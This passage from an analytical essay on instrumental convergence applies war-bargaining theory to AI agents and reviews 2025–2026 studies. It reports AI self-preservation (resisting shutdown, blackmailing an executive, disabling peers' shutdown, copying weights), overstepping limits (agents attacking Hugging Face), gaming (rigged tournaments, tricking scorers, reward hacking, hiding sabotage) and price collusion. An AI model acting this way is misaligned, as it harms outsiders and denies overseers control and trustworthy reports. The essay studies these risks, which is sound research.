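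Agent H also can't threaten Agent A, offer it a deal or learn from what it does. Harris and Suo say their conclusions are based on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic investigation. In early tests, they found that the results depended fairly strongly on how Agent A behaved while Agent H was learning.

### Why a deal usually exists

Agents that can negotiate have a reason not to fight, because fighting uses up some of what they are fighting over. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two parties dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each on average, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than $30.

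In general, suppose side A would win with probability p, and fighting would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, as fractions of what is at stake. Both prefer peace if side A's share x satisfies:

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

The width of this range is c_A + c_B, so some deal is better for both sides whenever war has a cost. This is true even when their goals are completely opposed, as they are over the $100.

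The argument applies only if neither side enjoys fighting or likes to gamble with everything it has. It wouldn't apply to Carlsmith's locusts, which like burning galaxies. But for agents like the paperclip agent, conflicting goals alone don't explain a war. We also need to know what stops them from making a deal they would both prefer to fighting.

### Why rational agents may still fight

Fearon's main explanations for war are private information and the inability to make binding promises. He also considers goods that can't be divided, but finds this explanation less convincing.

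Private information can lead to war by making the two sides disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory, each expects a war to be worth $80, and no division of $100 satisfies both. Rational agents with the same evidence should make the same estimate, so if they disagree, one must know something the other doesn't. That side could reveal what it knows, but both sides gain by exaggerating their strength, so neither can take the other's word. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. Fearon argues that they would have had no reason to believe Japan if it claimed otherwise, and that Japan could have spoiled its plan by explaining how it expected to win.

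Greater capability would reduce some of these disagreements. Capable agents should make fewer errors when reasoning from shared evidence, and AI systems might be able to prove what they intend by letting others inspect their code. But they might also be better at bluffing, and they would still benefit more from keeping a plan of attack secret than from publishing it. Mistrust could even divide agents with the same final goal. Two agents that want to build the same house, but can't follow each other's reasoning, might both hoard bricks in case the other builds it wrong.

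Promises can fail even when neither side has any secrets. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. Repeated interaction doesn't solve the problem, because a gunslinger who is killed can't retaliate later.

The same problem can arise in the $100 example. If striking first raises a side's chance of winning to 80%, a surprise attack is worth $60. No division of the $100 can give both sides the $60 needed to keep them from attacking. If striking first raises the chance only to 60%, a surprise attack is worth $40, so neither side would attack if they could split the money evenly. Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first has often been large enough to rule out every deal. He thinks it more often narrows the range of deals, which makes other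 problems harder to overcome.

He considers shifts in power a more common cause of war. Suppose the river's water is worth 100 a year and each future year counts 90% as much as the one before, so the whole future is worth 1,000. An old agent has a 90% chance of winning a war against a new one this year, but only a 10% chance from next year on. Each loses 100 by fighting, and the winner keeps the river for good. Fighting now is worth 900 − 100 = 800 to the old agent. If it waits, fighting will be worth nothing to it next year, so the new agent can then take all the water without a war. Even if the new agent gives up the whole river this year, peace is worth only 100 to the old one.

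The new agent could prevent a war if it could permanently promise the old agent 85% of the water. That split would be worth 850 to the old agent and 150 to the new one, which is more than either expects from a war now. But next year the new agent would be strong enough to break the promise. The old agent doesn't expect the new one to start a war, but it attacks now because it would otherwise have to accept such a bad peace later.

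Rapid improvement in AI could produce shifts like this, either between AI systems or between the states that control them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's explanations to that rivalry and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because binding agreements are difficult to make. Capability may also help, since a program could perhaps commit itself in ways that a government can't, for example by running on hardware that lets others check its code and prevents secret changes. However, the agents would need such a method before the balance of power shifted.

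Indivisible goods are rarer than they look. Two princes couldn't share the Spanish throne, which was the subject of the dispute that began the Franco-Prussian War, but the parties to a dispute can usually offer money or a concession on something else. They can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for example, have drawn lots to allocate construction contracts. More capable agents would presumably be better at devising such arrangements. Drawing lots over the only good site for a dam would still require a binding promise, because the loser might prefer to fight once it knew the result.

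### When one side is much stronger

Even when a deal is possible, it may be bad for one side. If an AI system had a 99% chance of defeating humanity, but would suffer losses worth 1% of what was at stake in the fight, it would reject any deal that gave it less than 98%. Humanity could keep at most 2%, and less if the AI system found a way to win with smaller losses.

This limits the comfort we can take from relations between states. Rory Svarc points out that nation-states often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. A state may seek power and still give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this objection, but they reply that states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which requires roughly comparable power. Humans may be unable to deter vastly more powerful AI systems. They add that over the thousands of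 years they consider, wars between states also carry a serious risk of extinction-level catastrophe.

Their reply is strongest against the part of Svarc's argument that relies on deterrence. It doesn't show that a very powerful agent would want to attack, and an agent that gave even modest weight to human welfare might leave people with far more than they could win by force. We can't infer from the comparison with states whether AI systems will care about human welfare.

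Power might instead be spread among many AI systems. Suppose, as an invented example, that each superintelligent system has a 40% chance of sharing human values. If there is only one, humanity has a 40% chance of a good future and a 60% chance of disaster. If there are many and they bargain, those that share human values might secure about 40% of all resources, which most people would prefer to the gamble. Cappelen and colleagues say this is a very simple model that might fail for several reasons. The systems might fight rather than bargain. Hostile systems might find it easy to destroy humanity even with friendly ones present. Safety might make the friendly systems less capable, which would weaken their bargaining position.

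On the other hand, an agent surrounded by equals would have less to hope for from a bid for power, as Tarsney argued.

### What depends on the environment

The danger from power-seeking depends on whether agents' actions can affect one another, as well as on their goals. Turner, who led the original work on POWER, illustrates this with a universe divided in two, with you in one half and an AI system in the other. You choose the system's goal at the start, but after that nothing in either half can affect the other. The system may pursue a goal you would hate and gather all the energy it can reach, but if it cares only about what its actions cause, it has no reason to seek power over you.

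Real agents will seldom have a wall like that between them, but taking things from others can be easy or hard. If the theorem agent keeps its water in a guarded reservoir, the paperclip agent would need a lot of resources to capture it, and a deal would probably take fewer. If one easy cyberattack could give the paperclip agent permanent control of every pump on the river, it would have much less reason to bargain. Equal strength wouldn't change this, because both agents would be tempted to attack first.

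A water meter that neither agent can tamper with would make an agreement easier to keep. Each would know when the other had cheated and could respond by overpumping the next year. But the meter would do little good if a single year of overpumping could destroy the other agent. Repeated dealings support cooperation only when the cheated agent remains strong enough to retaliate, which again depends on the balance of power and how easy it is to attack.

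How people treat AI systems is part of the environment too. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI systems may live in hostile conditions, where people constantly destroy and replace them, take what they produce and frustrate most of their goals. Under those conditions, a desire for self-preservation would be more likely to lead to catastrophe. Frequent replacement could also undermine repeated cooperation. If the theorem agent expected its operators to replace it next year with a system that didn't care about theorems, the threat of losing water in later years would give it little reason to be modest now.

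## What AI agents have done when they share an environment

The paperclip agent and the theorem agent are imaginary, but developers now run real AI agents side by side on shared computers, where one agent can undo another's work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, deliberately created such a conflict and describes what happened in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).

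### Three agents and one program

Anthropic assigned three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one Python program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. All three had to install their work on the same machine. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs with each model it tested.

Every model soon interpreted the others' changes as deliberate interference. The agents stopped one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised their sabotage, sometimes as another agent's work. Nobody had told them to compete, but incompatible instructions on a shared machine were enough to make them do so. This supports the view that different goals lead to conflict by default.

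How the conflict ended depended on the model. Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to stand down or resolve the conflict another way. Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98%). Most runs with two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours.

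Truces tended to begin when the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They then apologised in written notes, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. This fits Fearon's point that private information can cause fights that neither side wants. But in his examples each side gains by hiding what it knows, and these agents could have explained their instructions at the start and lost little.

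After the agents learned why the others were interfering, they still had to decide which language to use. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents proposed a tournament to see which version of the program performed best. In the example Anthropic describes, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to get caught doing so. Rust won, and the other two agents handed over the program.

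The Rust agent bargained much as theory predicts, seeking a deal that served its own goal. Theory explains the losing agents' behaviour less well, because nothing forced them to honour the result, and honouring it meant giving up the job their users had assigned. An agent that cared only about having the program in its own language would have had a reason to start fighting again. These agents seem to have had other values, such as keeping agreements or not harming colleagues, so their settlement is weak evidence about what single-minded agents would do.

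Anthropic does not think that the willingness to settle simply increases with capability. Mythos agents often locked the others out first and made peace afterwards, and a more capable agent can use force sooner. The experiment can't fully isolate the effect of capability, because the models also differ in age and training. If Anthropic had trained its newer models to cooperate, for example, that training would have made truces more common. The 120 runs give a good estimate of what Mythos 5 does in this situation, but the comparison covers only a few models from one company.

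The agents in each run were also copies of one another, so whatever makes one Mythos 5 agent ready to stop will probably affect the other two. A truce needs all three to agree. If they decided independently, each would have to agree more than 99% of the time to reach a 98% truce rate. A single agent from another developer might have refused to stop and kept the fight going.

### How alike copies are

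Copies of one model can make surprisingly similar choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another group asked to make something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program.

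Common descent explains the agents' agreement much better than convergence does. Agents that converge because of a task's requirements should agree on the features that matter to the task and differ in arbitrary ones. These agents agreed on arbitrary features such as that title, which is not the only good solution to any problem.

Similar agents can still fail to cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents could talk to each other, but they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards. Two agents that always make the same choice would do better to cooperate, but they have to recognise that their choices will match.

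Agents that behave alike can also make scarcity worse. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they flooded the system with automatic requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Agents with more varied habits might have left some capacity free.

Agents with opposed interests coordinated their prices in one experiment. Between three and eight agents competed as sellers with identical costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. This avoided conflict between the sellers but would have left their customers paying more. The theory of repeated games allows for such coordination, because a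 seller can answer a price cut with one of its own. The sellers' similarity probably helped, since they had the same costs and would tend to think of the same price.

Other agents, in groups of 10 to 80, wrote a game together. The earlier models often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their work accepted.

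Even agents with the same goal can fail to cooperate. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four copies of a model. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the right answer depended on facts that only one agent had. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The agents had no motive to hide anything, so conflicting goals can't explain the failures.

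Identical agents can also divide up work once their experiences differ. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to find security flaws in 15 software projects, along with a forum where they could talk. Some built tools, and the agents specialised in different kinds of flaw. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of cooperation, because the group processed about four times as much text and made roughly half of its finds in code the separate agents hadn't been told to search. In the code that both searched, the two methods found about as many flaws for the same amount of text processed.

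### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents cooperated without permission. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other.

OpenAI later let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared system for installing software. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts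 AI models and datasets.

The agents wanted to pass their tasks, but many were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. Agents with such tasks looked for a general way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked, and stealing answers seems to have mattered less. They most wanted to get around a review of each agent's recorded actions, but OpenAI's set-up didn't include one.

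Agents with different tasks converged on the same means here. Each agent's goal was to pass its own task, and nearly all of them would have benefited from knowing about the scorer, having access to more computers and controlling the records. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted this pattern, in which agents seek information and resources that nobody asked them to seek. It also meets the condition that Yudkowsky's chess example left open, because the different tasks led to the same subproblem.

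However, the range of goals was narrow. Breaking into one program and breaking into another are far more alike than making paperclips and cleaning a river. The agents also had similar origins. About 95% of those involved in the attack were copies of a single research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident primarily to one internal model and adds that the models had reduced safeguards.

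We therefore can't treat 700 attackers as 700 independent pieces of evidence. Statisticians correct for this with a formula for the effective size of a sample, where n is the number of cases and ρ is the average correlation between any two of them:

effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nobody has measured ρ, the correlation between these agents. 700 agents would count as about ten independent ones if ρ were 0.1, and about two if it were 0.5.

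A small episode shows how hard it is to tell whether agents in such a group converged on a strategy or got it from a common source. On 9 July, one agent set up a personal mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea when too many messages were cluttering the main board. Wijk and colleagues believe that it had not seen the first mailbox. Mailboxes then spread because other agents copied the second one, which was not convergence. The two inventions look like convergence, since both agents faced the same clutter and found the same solution, but the agents were probably copies of the same model, which could also explain why they had the same idea.

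### Why the agents helped one another

Some agents risked their own chances of passing to run experiments for the group. Agents that were nearly out of time often volunteered to plant devices that would report on the scorer after they had gone, and one described its contribution as altruistic. The theory of repeated games doesn't easily explain this, because an agent close to its last step has little to gain or lose from what the others do later.

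The sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Some recruiting agents looked for others with little time left, and pressured agents that thought they had almost nothing to lose because they believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing a forbidden answer. The agent that first proposed the reporting devices removed its own shortly before finishing, judging that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. Agents also made some ordinary trades, such as when one offered to look after another's files if the other did the same for it.

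Most of the cooperation seems to have come from a general readiness to help. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought the research would be useful to everyone and were inclined to help their peers. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases, which might explain this inclination, although the investigators did not have the scope to check. If so, OpenAI's agents were cooperative because of their training and did not need to bargain with each other first.

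Agents rarely refused to take part. One agent called the attack malicious and decided not to join, according to reasoning quoted by a reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there was no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

Shared aims did not prevent all conflict within the group. Agents developed rules for who could change a shared file and for vetoing risky plans. In one case, a deputy waited for objections before replacing a file that a silent colleague was responsible for, but another agent announced a risky plan and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began publishing digital keys so that others could check who had written a message.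 They sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July, although at least one agent accepted a signature without checking it. Wary agents would need this kind of verification to rely on one another's promises, but these agents were on the same side and invented it mostly to avoid confusion.

The agents cooperated with one another and attacked Hugging Face, an outsider that had something they wanted and had taken no part in their bargaining. The sellers likewise cooperated at their customers' expense. Capable agents may settle their differences without including people in the settlement.

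The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. They warn that it often adopted the agents' viewpoint and may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were. The incident also happened under unusual conditions. In its technical report, OpenAI maintains that the guardrails it uses on released products would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

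### Protecting other models from shutdown

The classic argument for survival gives an agent a reason to keep a different agent running only if that agent is useful to it. Two studies in 2026 tested whether models would protect each other anyway.

Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models a simple task that would lead to another model being shut down. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of good relations with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro secretly copied the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, in up to 97% of trials. These are the most extreme results, so we can't infer from them how often a typical model would do the same.

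A second article by Fortune (2026) describes the study as a working paper and quotes its claim that all seven models went to extraordinary lengths to protect the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so openly, by refusing to carry out the task, according to Gizmodo's *LLMs Will Protect Each Other if Threatened, Study Finds*. An operator can respond to an open refusal, but not to sabotage that stays hidden. Gizmodo also reports that the models resisted their own shutdown more strongly when another model was present.

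The computer scientist Dawn Song, whose team ran the experiments, told Fortune that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing any task or goal. This makes it less likely that the models protected their peers in order to achieve something else, but it doesn't explain why they did it. One explanation the researchers consider is that models pick up patterns of loyalty from human data, which would make the shared behavior a case of common descent.

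A later study from Stuttgart and Oxford, which Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026) credits to Thilo Hagendorff and his team, went further in removing ordinary motives for sabotage. The researchers gave the agents no work that a shutdown would interrupt and asked them only to explore their surroundings, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026). Across 17 models, agents sabotaged the mechanism for shutting down another agent in 38.3% of trials, compared with 8.4% of control trials. Some of the interference seems to have had other causes, since it also occurred in control trials, but the difference of about 30 percentage points still needs explaining.

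The rate depended heavily on the circumstances:

| Change to the set-up | Effect on sabotage |
|---|---|
| More agents present | Rose |
| Shutdown appears more final | Rose |
| Explicit ban on interfering | Fell, but some remained |
| Agent facing shutdown is a stranger | Fell |
| Shutdown presented as routine | Fell considerably |
| Agents have an unrelated task | Almost disappeared |
| The agents' task itself triggers the shutdown | Rose again |

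Some of this behavior could come from agents reasoning about consequences. A routine shutdown may do less harm than a final one, for example, and a familiar partner may be more useful than a stranger. But the effect of the unrelated task is hard to explain by instrumental convergence, under which agents protect others because they are useful for some goal. These agents protected their partners most when they had no assigned goal and largely stopped once they were given an unrelated task.

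Shared training on human writing seems the better explanation for the agents' similar behavior. Human writing contains many stories in which companions save one another from death, and an agent with nothing to do but look around might treat its situation as one of them. The agents' language also supports this explanation, since Stuttgarter Zeitung describes it as emotional and mentions talk of murder. With 17 models involved, one developer's training methods are less likely to be responsible, but the models could still share a source in human text.

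We can't tell from either study how agents would behave if they needed each other. To find out, researchers could give an agent a long task that it can finish only with a partner's help, then compare how often it protects that partner with how often it protects an equally familiar agent it doesn't need. If it protected the partner it needed much more often, that would be evidence that agents protect one another as a means to their goals.

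## Whether AI systems tested alone share means and values

A model tested alone has no partner to protect or rival to outwit, so its reasons for resisting shutdown are easier to study. If Omohundro's argument describes real systems, capable models from different companies should all tend to interfere with a shutdown that would leave their work unfinished. In the main tests of 2025, some models interfered in most trials and others never did.

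### Shutdown during a maths test

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of easy maths problems on a computer that the models controlled by typing commands (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*). Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. The model could allow the shutdown and leave the remaining problems unsolved, or it could prevent it, for example by replacing the script with one that did nothing. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems (*Revisiting the shutdown problem*).

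In Palisade's early runs, OpenAI's o3 avoided shutdown in 79 of 100 trials when it had no instruction about whether to allow it. The number fell to 7 when it was told to allow shutdown. With that instruction, OpenAI's codex-mini interfered in 12 trials and o4-mini in one, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 always complied. In later tests with other prompts and newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 all interfered in at least some trials, and the highest rate for any combination of model and prompt was 97%.

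The wording of the prompt strongly affected how much models interfered with shutdown. They interfered more when the prompt suggested that their survival was at stake, and less when it clearly and forcefully told them to allow shutdown. They were less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing orders, even though models are supposed to put those orders ahead of a user's requests.

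Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, doubted that the models were protecting themselves. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* they point out that the models were told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, but not which came first. When they added that allowing shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. A model trying to preserve itself would presumably have kept interfering. But ambiguity can't explain all of Palisade's results, because some models in the later tests interfered despite an explicit instruction not to.

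*Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates three claims that people might base on such tests: that some present systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will do so too unless developers intervene substantially, and that some will resist even when this would lead to an existential catastrophe. The paper accepts that Palisade's tests support the claim about present systems, but questions whether they support the claim about catastrophe. It adds that most of the results for twelve of the models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

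That reading seems reasonable. If any capable agent would adopt survival as a means, there must be a reason some models always complied. Their goals may have included following instructions as well as finishing the problems, just as the river agent's goals also include obeying its operators.

### Blackmail at an invented company

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's test of sixteen models from several developers. Each model handled email for an invented company and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. It could send emails without approval, so it could threaten to reveal the affair.

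| Model | Trials with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| o3 (adapted scenario) | 9% |
| o4-mini (adapted scenario) | 1% |

Anthropic adapted the scenario for o3 and o4-mini because they often misunderstood the original. Even so, it is surprising that o3 seldom resorted to blackmail, since it avoided shutdown more often than any other model in Palisade's early runs. If some models had a stronger general drive to survive than others, we would expect those models to resist most in both tests. The results look more like responses to particular situations.

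Lynch and colleagues also investigated what triggered the blackmail. In some versions, the company's new direction conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions, but nobody planned to replace the model. In others, the model faced replacement without any conflict of goals. Either condition was enough to make some models misbehave. Some still resorted to blackmail when the scenario made clear that the replacement would pursue the same goal.

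This is hard to explain as a means to the assigned goal, because the replacement would serve that goal just as well. Either the models tried to survive for some other reason, or they did not work out how being replaced would affect the goal.

The researchers also had Claude Opus 4 state whether it thought the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the trials where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. A model's statement doesn't prove what it has concluded, but the difference makes it less likely that Claude was merely acting out the drama the testers seemed to want.

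*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's account of these experiments as study material. In that account, Anthropic reports that models from every major provider tested showed at least some willingness to do harm, and attributes this to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. Anthropic also says it knew of no such case in real use at the time. The models wrote out strategic reasoning before they acted, but a model trained on many thrillers could also write such reasoning, so the text alone doesn't show why a model chose blackmail.

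### Three explanations and what each predicts

A model may interfere with its own shutdown because it has a goal and works out that staying on would help achieve that goal. It may be imitating human text, in which machines and employees under threat often fight back. Or it may be repeating a habit that training rewarded. A model that was rewarded thousands of times for getting past broken software and missing files might treat a shutdown script as another obstacle. Palisade's researchers thought something like this could explain their results.

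All three explanations predict some interference in the basic tests, so we need to change the tests to separate them.

| Change to the test | Reasoning from a goal | Imitating human text | Repeating a trained habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A successor will finish the task | Interference falls | Little change | Little change |
| The task is already complete | Interference falls | Little change if the scene still suggests a threat | Interference falls |
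| Dull technical wording, same facts | Little change | Interference falls | Little change |
| Interference is certain to fail | Interference falls | Little change | Little change at first |

How much a result helps distinguish between explanations depends on how much its probability differs between them. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of interfering in the basic test if it reasons from its goal, and a 70% chance if it imitates text. Interference then multiplies the odds in favour of goal reasoning by only 80/70, or about 1.14. Now suppose the model knows that a successor will finish the task, which lowers the chance to 10% under goal reasoning but leaves it at 70% under imitation. Interference then divides those odds by seven.

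By this standard, the most informative result so far is that blackmail persisted even when the replacement shared the model's goal, which counts against the explanation that the model was reasoning from its assigned goal. The effect of survival language in Palisade's prompts also fits imitation, although a permanent shutdown could threaten more of a model's future work than a temporary one. Lynch and colleagues admit that their scenario put the important facts close together, which may have made blackmail seem the natural next step, as it would in a story. However, some models also misbehaved when they faced only a conflict of goals, so the goal mattered too.

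In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, including by sabotaging safety research. When the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but misbehaved much less in other ways. A simple habit can't explain this difference, because training rewarded the same actions in both cases. A better explanation is that the model had learned from human text what kind of character cheats when it shouldn't, and took on the rest of that character's behaviour.

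### Habits or a desire for high scores

In The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu blames AI models' cheating, concealment, flattery and overconfident wrong answers mostly on companies training them to increase user approval, engagement, task completion and test scores. He sees no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better. He recommends simpler measures and narrower applications.

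Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks training on scores gives models something more like a final goal. According to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

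This gives some support to the idea that the model has a goal. A person who wants a high grade will look for a safer way to cheat after getting caught, whereas a mere habit of cheating should weaken under punishment. But developers can punish only the cheating they detect. If a model cheats openly in 10% of its attempts and covertly in another 10%, and training penalises only the open cheating, the covert cheating could remain or even spread without the model planning to hide anything.

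If Christiano is right, models from different companies might already share the final goal of getting high scores, because the companies train them in similar ways. The models could still converge independently on controlling the scorer as a means to that goal.

It would also make tests of instrumental convergence harder to interpret. A researcher might tell one model to make paperclips and another to clean a river, then find that both tried to disable their supervisor. The models would seem to be using the same means for different goals, when both were pursuing a high score.

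### Systematic and scattered failures

If a model reasons well from a stable goal, it should fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) test for this in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from Anthropic researchers. They ask the same model the same question many times and split its average squared error into bias, which comes from the distance between its average answer and the truth, and variance, which comes from the spread of its answers.

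Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all of it due to bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it is due to variance, because its average answer is correct.

We can apply the same arithmetic to shutdown tests. Score a trial 1 if the model interferes and 0 if it complies, and treat 0 as the right result. If the model interferes with probability p, its average squared error is p, which splits into:

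p = p² + p(1 − p)

Here p² is the bias part and p(1 − p) the variance part, so the share due to variance is 1 − p. Variance made up 21% of o3's error when it had no instruction to allow shutdown, and 93% when it had the instruction. Adding one instruction therefore changed the model's failures on the same task from mostly systematic to mostly scattered.

Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more scattered as tasks became harder. They expect future AI systems to cause something like industrial accidents more often than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, even agents that shared an instrumental goal might not act alike, because each would fail in a different way before completing a long plan.

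In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) accepts the measurements but not the conclusion that organisations should concentrate on preventing accidents. Kinne objects that the method needs a known right answer, such as a test's answer key, and that it measures whether a model's outputs agree with one another, not whether they match reality. This matters for power-seeking because an agent can gain influence in many ways, and no answer key lists them. An agent that tries a different route to the same resources each time would seem inconsistent to anyone who compared its individual actions.

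### Power-seeking without a workable plan

Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments are about agents that seek power because it would help them. Brad Taylor's *Misguided power-seeking* (2026) suggests that AI systems may seek power with no realistic chance of success.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of completing its task if it cooperates with its operators. Seizing control of the data centre would guarantee success, but the attempt has only a 1% chance of working, and failure would end the task. Trying to take control therefore gives the model only a 1% chance of completing the task, so a model that reasoned correctly from its goal would cooperate.

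Brad Taylor gives two reasons why a real model might try anyway. It may tend to seek power whether or not power is useful, because reinforcement learning rewarded similar behaviour or because it has taken on a power-seeking persona from characters in its training text. Its abilities may also be uneven. Training works best on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as breaking into a program, so a model may become excellent at these while remaining poor at judging whether a step contributes to a larger plan. Such a model could carry out a dangerous attack as part of a plan that was never going to work.

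He thinks this danger will arrive before the danger from rational power-seeking, because the model needs only enough skill to carry out the separate steps. He recommends more effort on option control, which means limiting what AI systems can do, whatever their goals. Option control might also help against more competent systems later.

A defender of instrumental convergence could reply that the thesis was always about agents that are good at choosing means. Yudkowsky expected convergence to increase with skill, so bad plans from a system with poor judgement don't refute him. As its judgement improved, the system would either give up hopeless attempts or start making attempts that could succeed. But if the thesis is only about skilled agents, incidents involving weaker systems, such as hopeless bids for power, can't easily confirm it.

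Another possible reply is that failed attempts would warn developers. This may be true when an attempt does little harm before it fails, but it is less reassuring if a model shuts down a hospital's computers as the first step of an impossible plan.

The agents in the July attack on Hugging Face were mostly trying to understand the scorer, a narrower aim than the misguided power-seeking the attack might suggest. Christiano considers the attack close to the pattern an AI takeover would follow. According to Christiano and Wiblin, the main things missing were the ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles to overcome. Without those, the attack shows only that agents exceeded their authority for a limited purpose, which most of the writers who doubt catastrophe could accept.

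### Whether the thesis predicted the results

Instrumental convergence was a prediction about machines that did not yet exist, so we might hope to judge it by how they turned out. *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) groups the thesis with other sweeping predictions that people made before they had data, which rarely came true. Arepo argues that people have used the term so loosely that the thesis may have made no meaningful prediction at all. Even on the best interpretation Arepo can find, its record is much worse than we should want from a model of AI behaviour. Arepo admits to not being an expert in the field and to generalising from limited reading.

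The complaint about vague definitions applies to much of the informal discussion but not to all the literature. Turner and colleagues specify which reward functions they count, and Tarsney distinguishes a weak tendency from a near-certainty. But this precision has not led to much success in predicting behavior. Tarsney thinks the claim about power is at least partly true but may have limited predictive use. No one could have predicted from the theorems that o3 would interfere in 79 trials and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in almost none.

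Even if armchair predictions have often been wrong, that is weak evidence against this one. Arguments about machines could fail for many reasons, and we would still have to check whether any of those reasons apply here.

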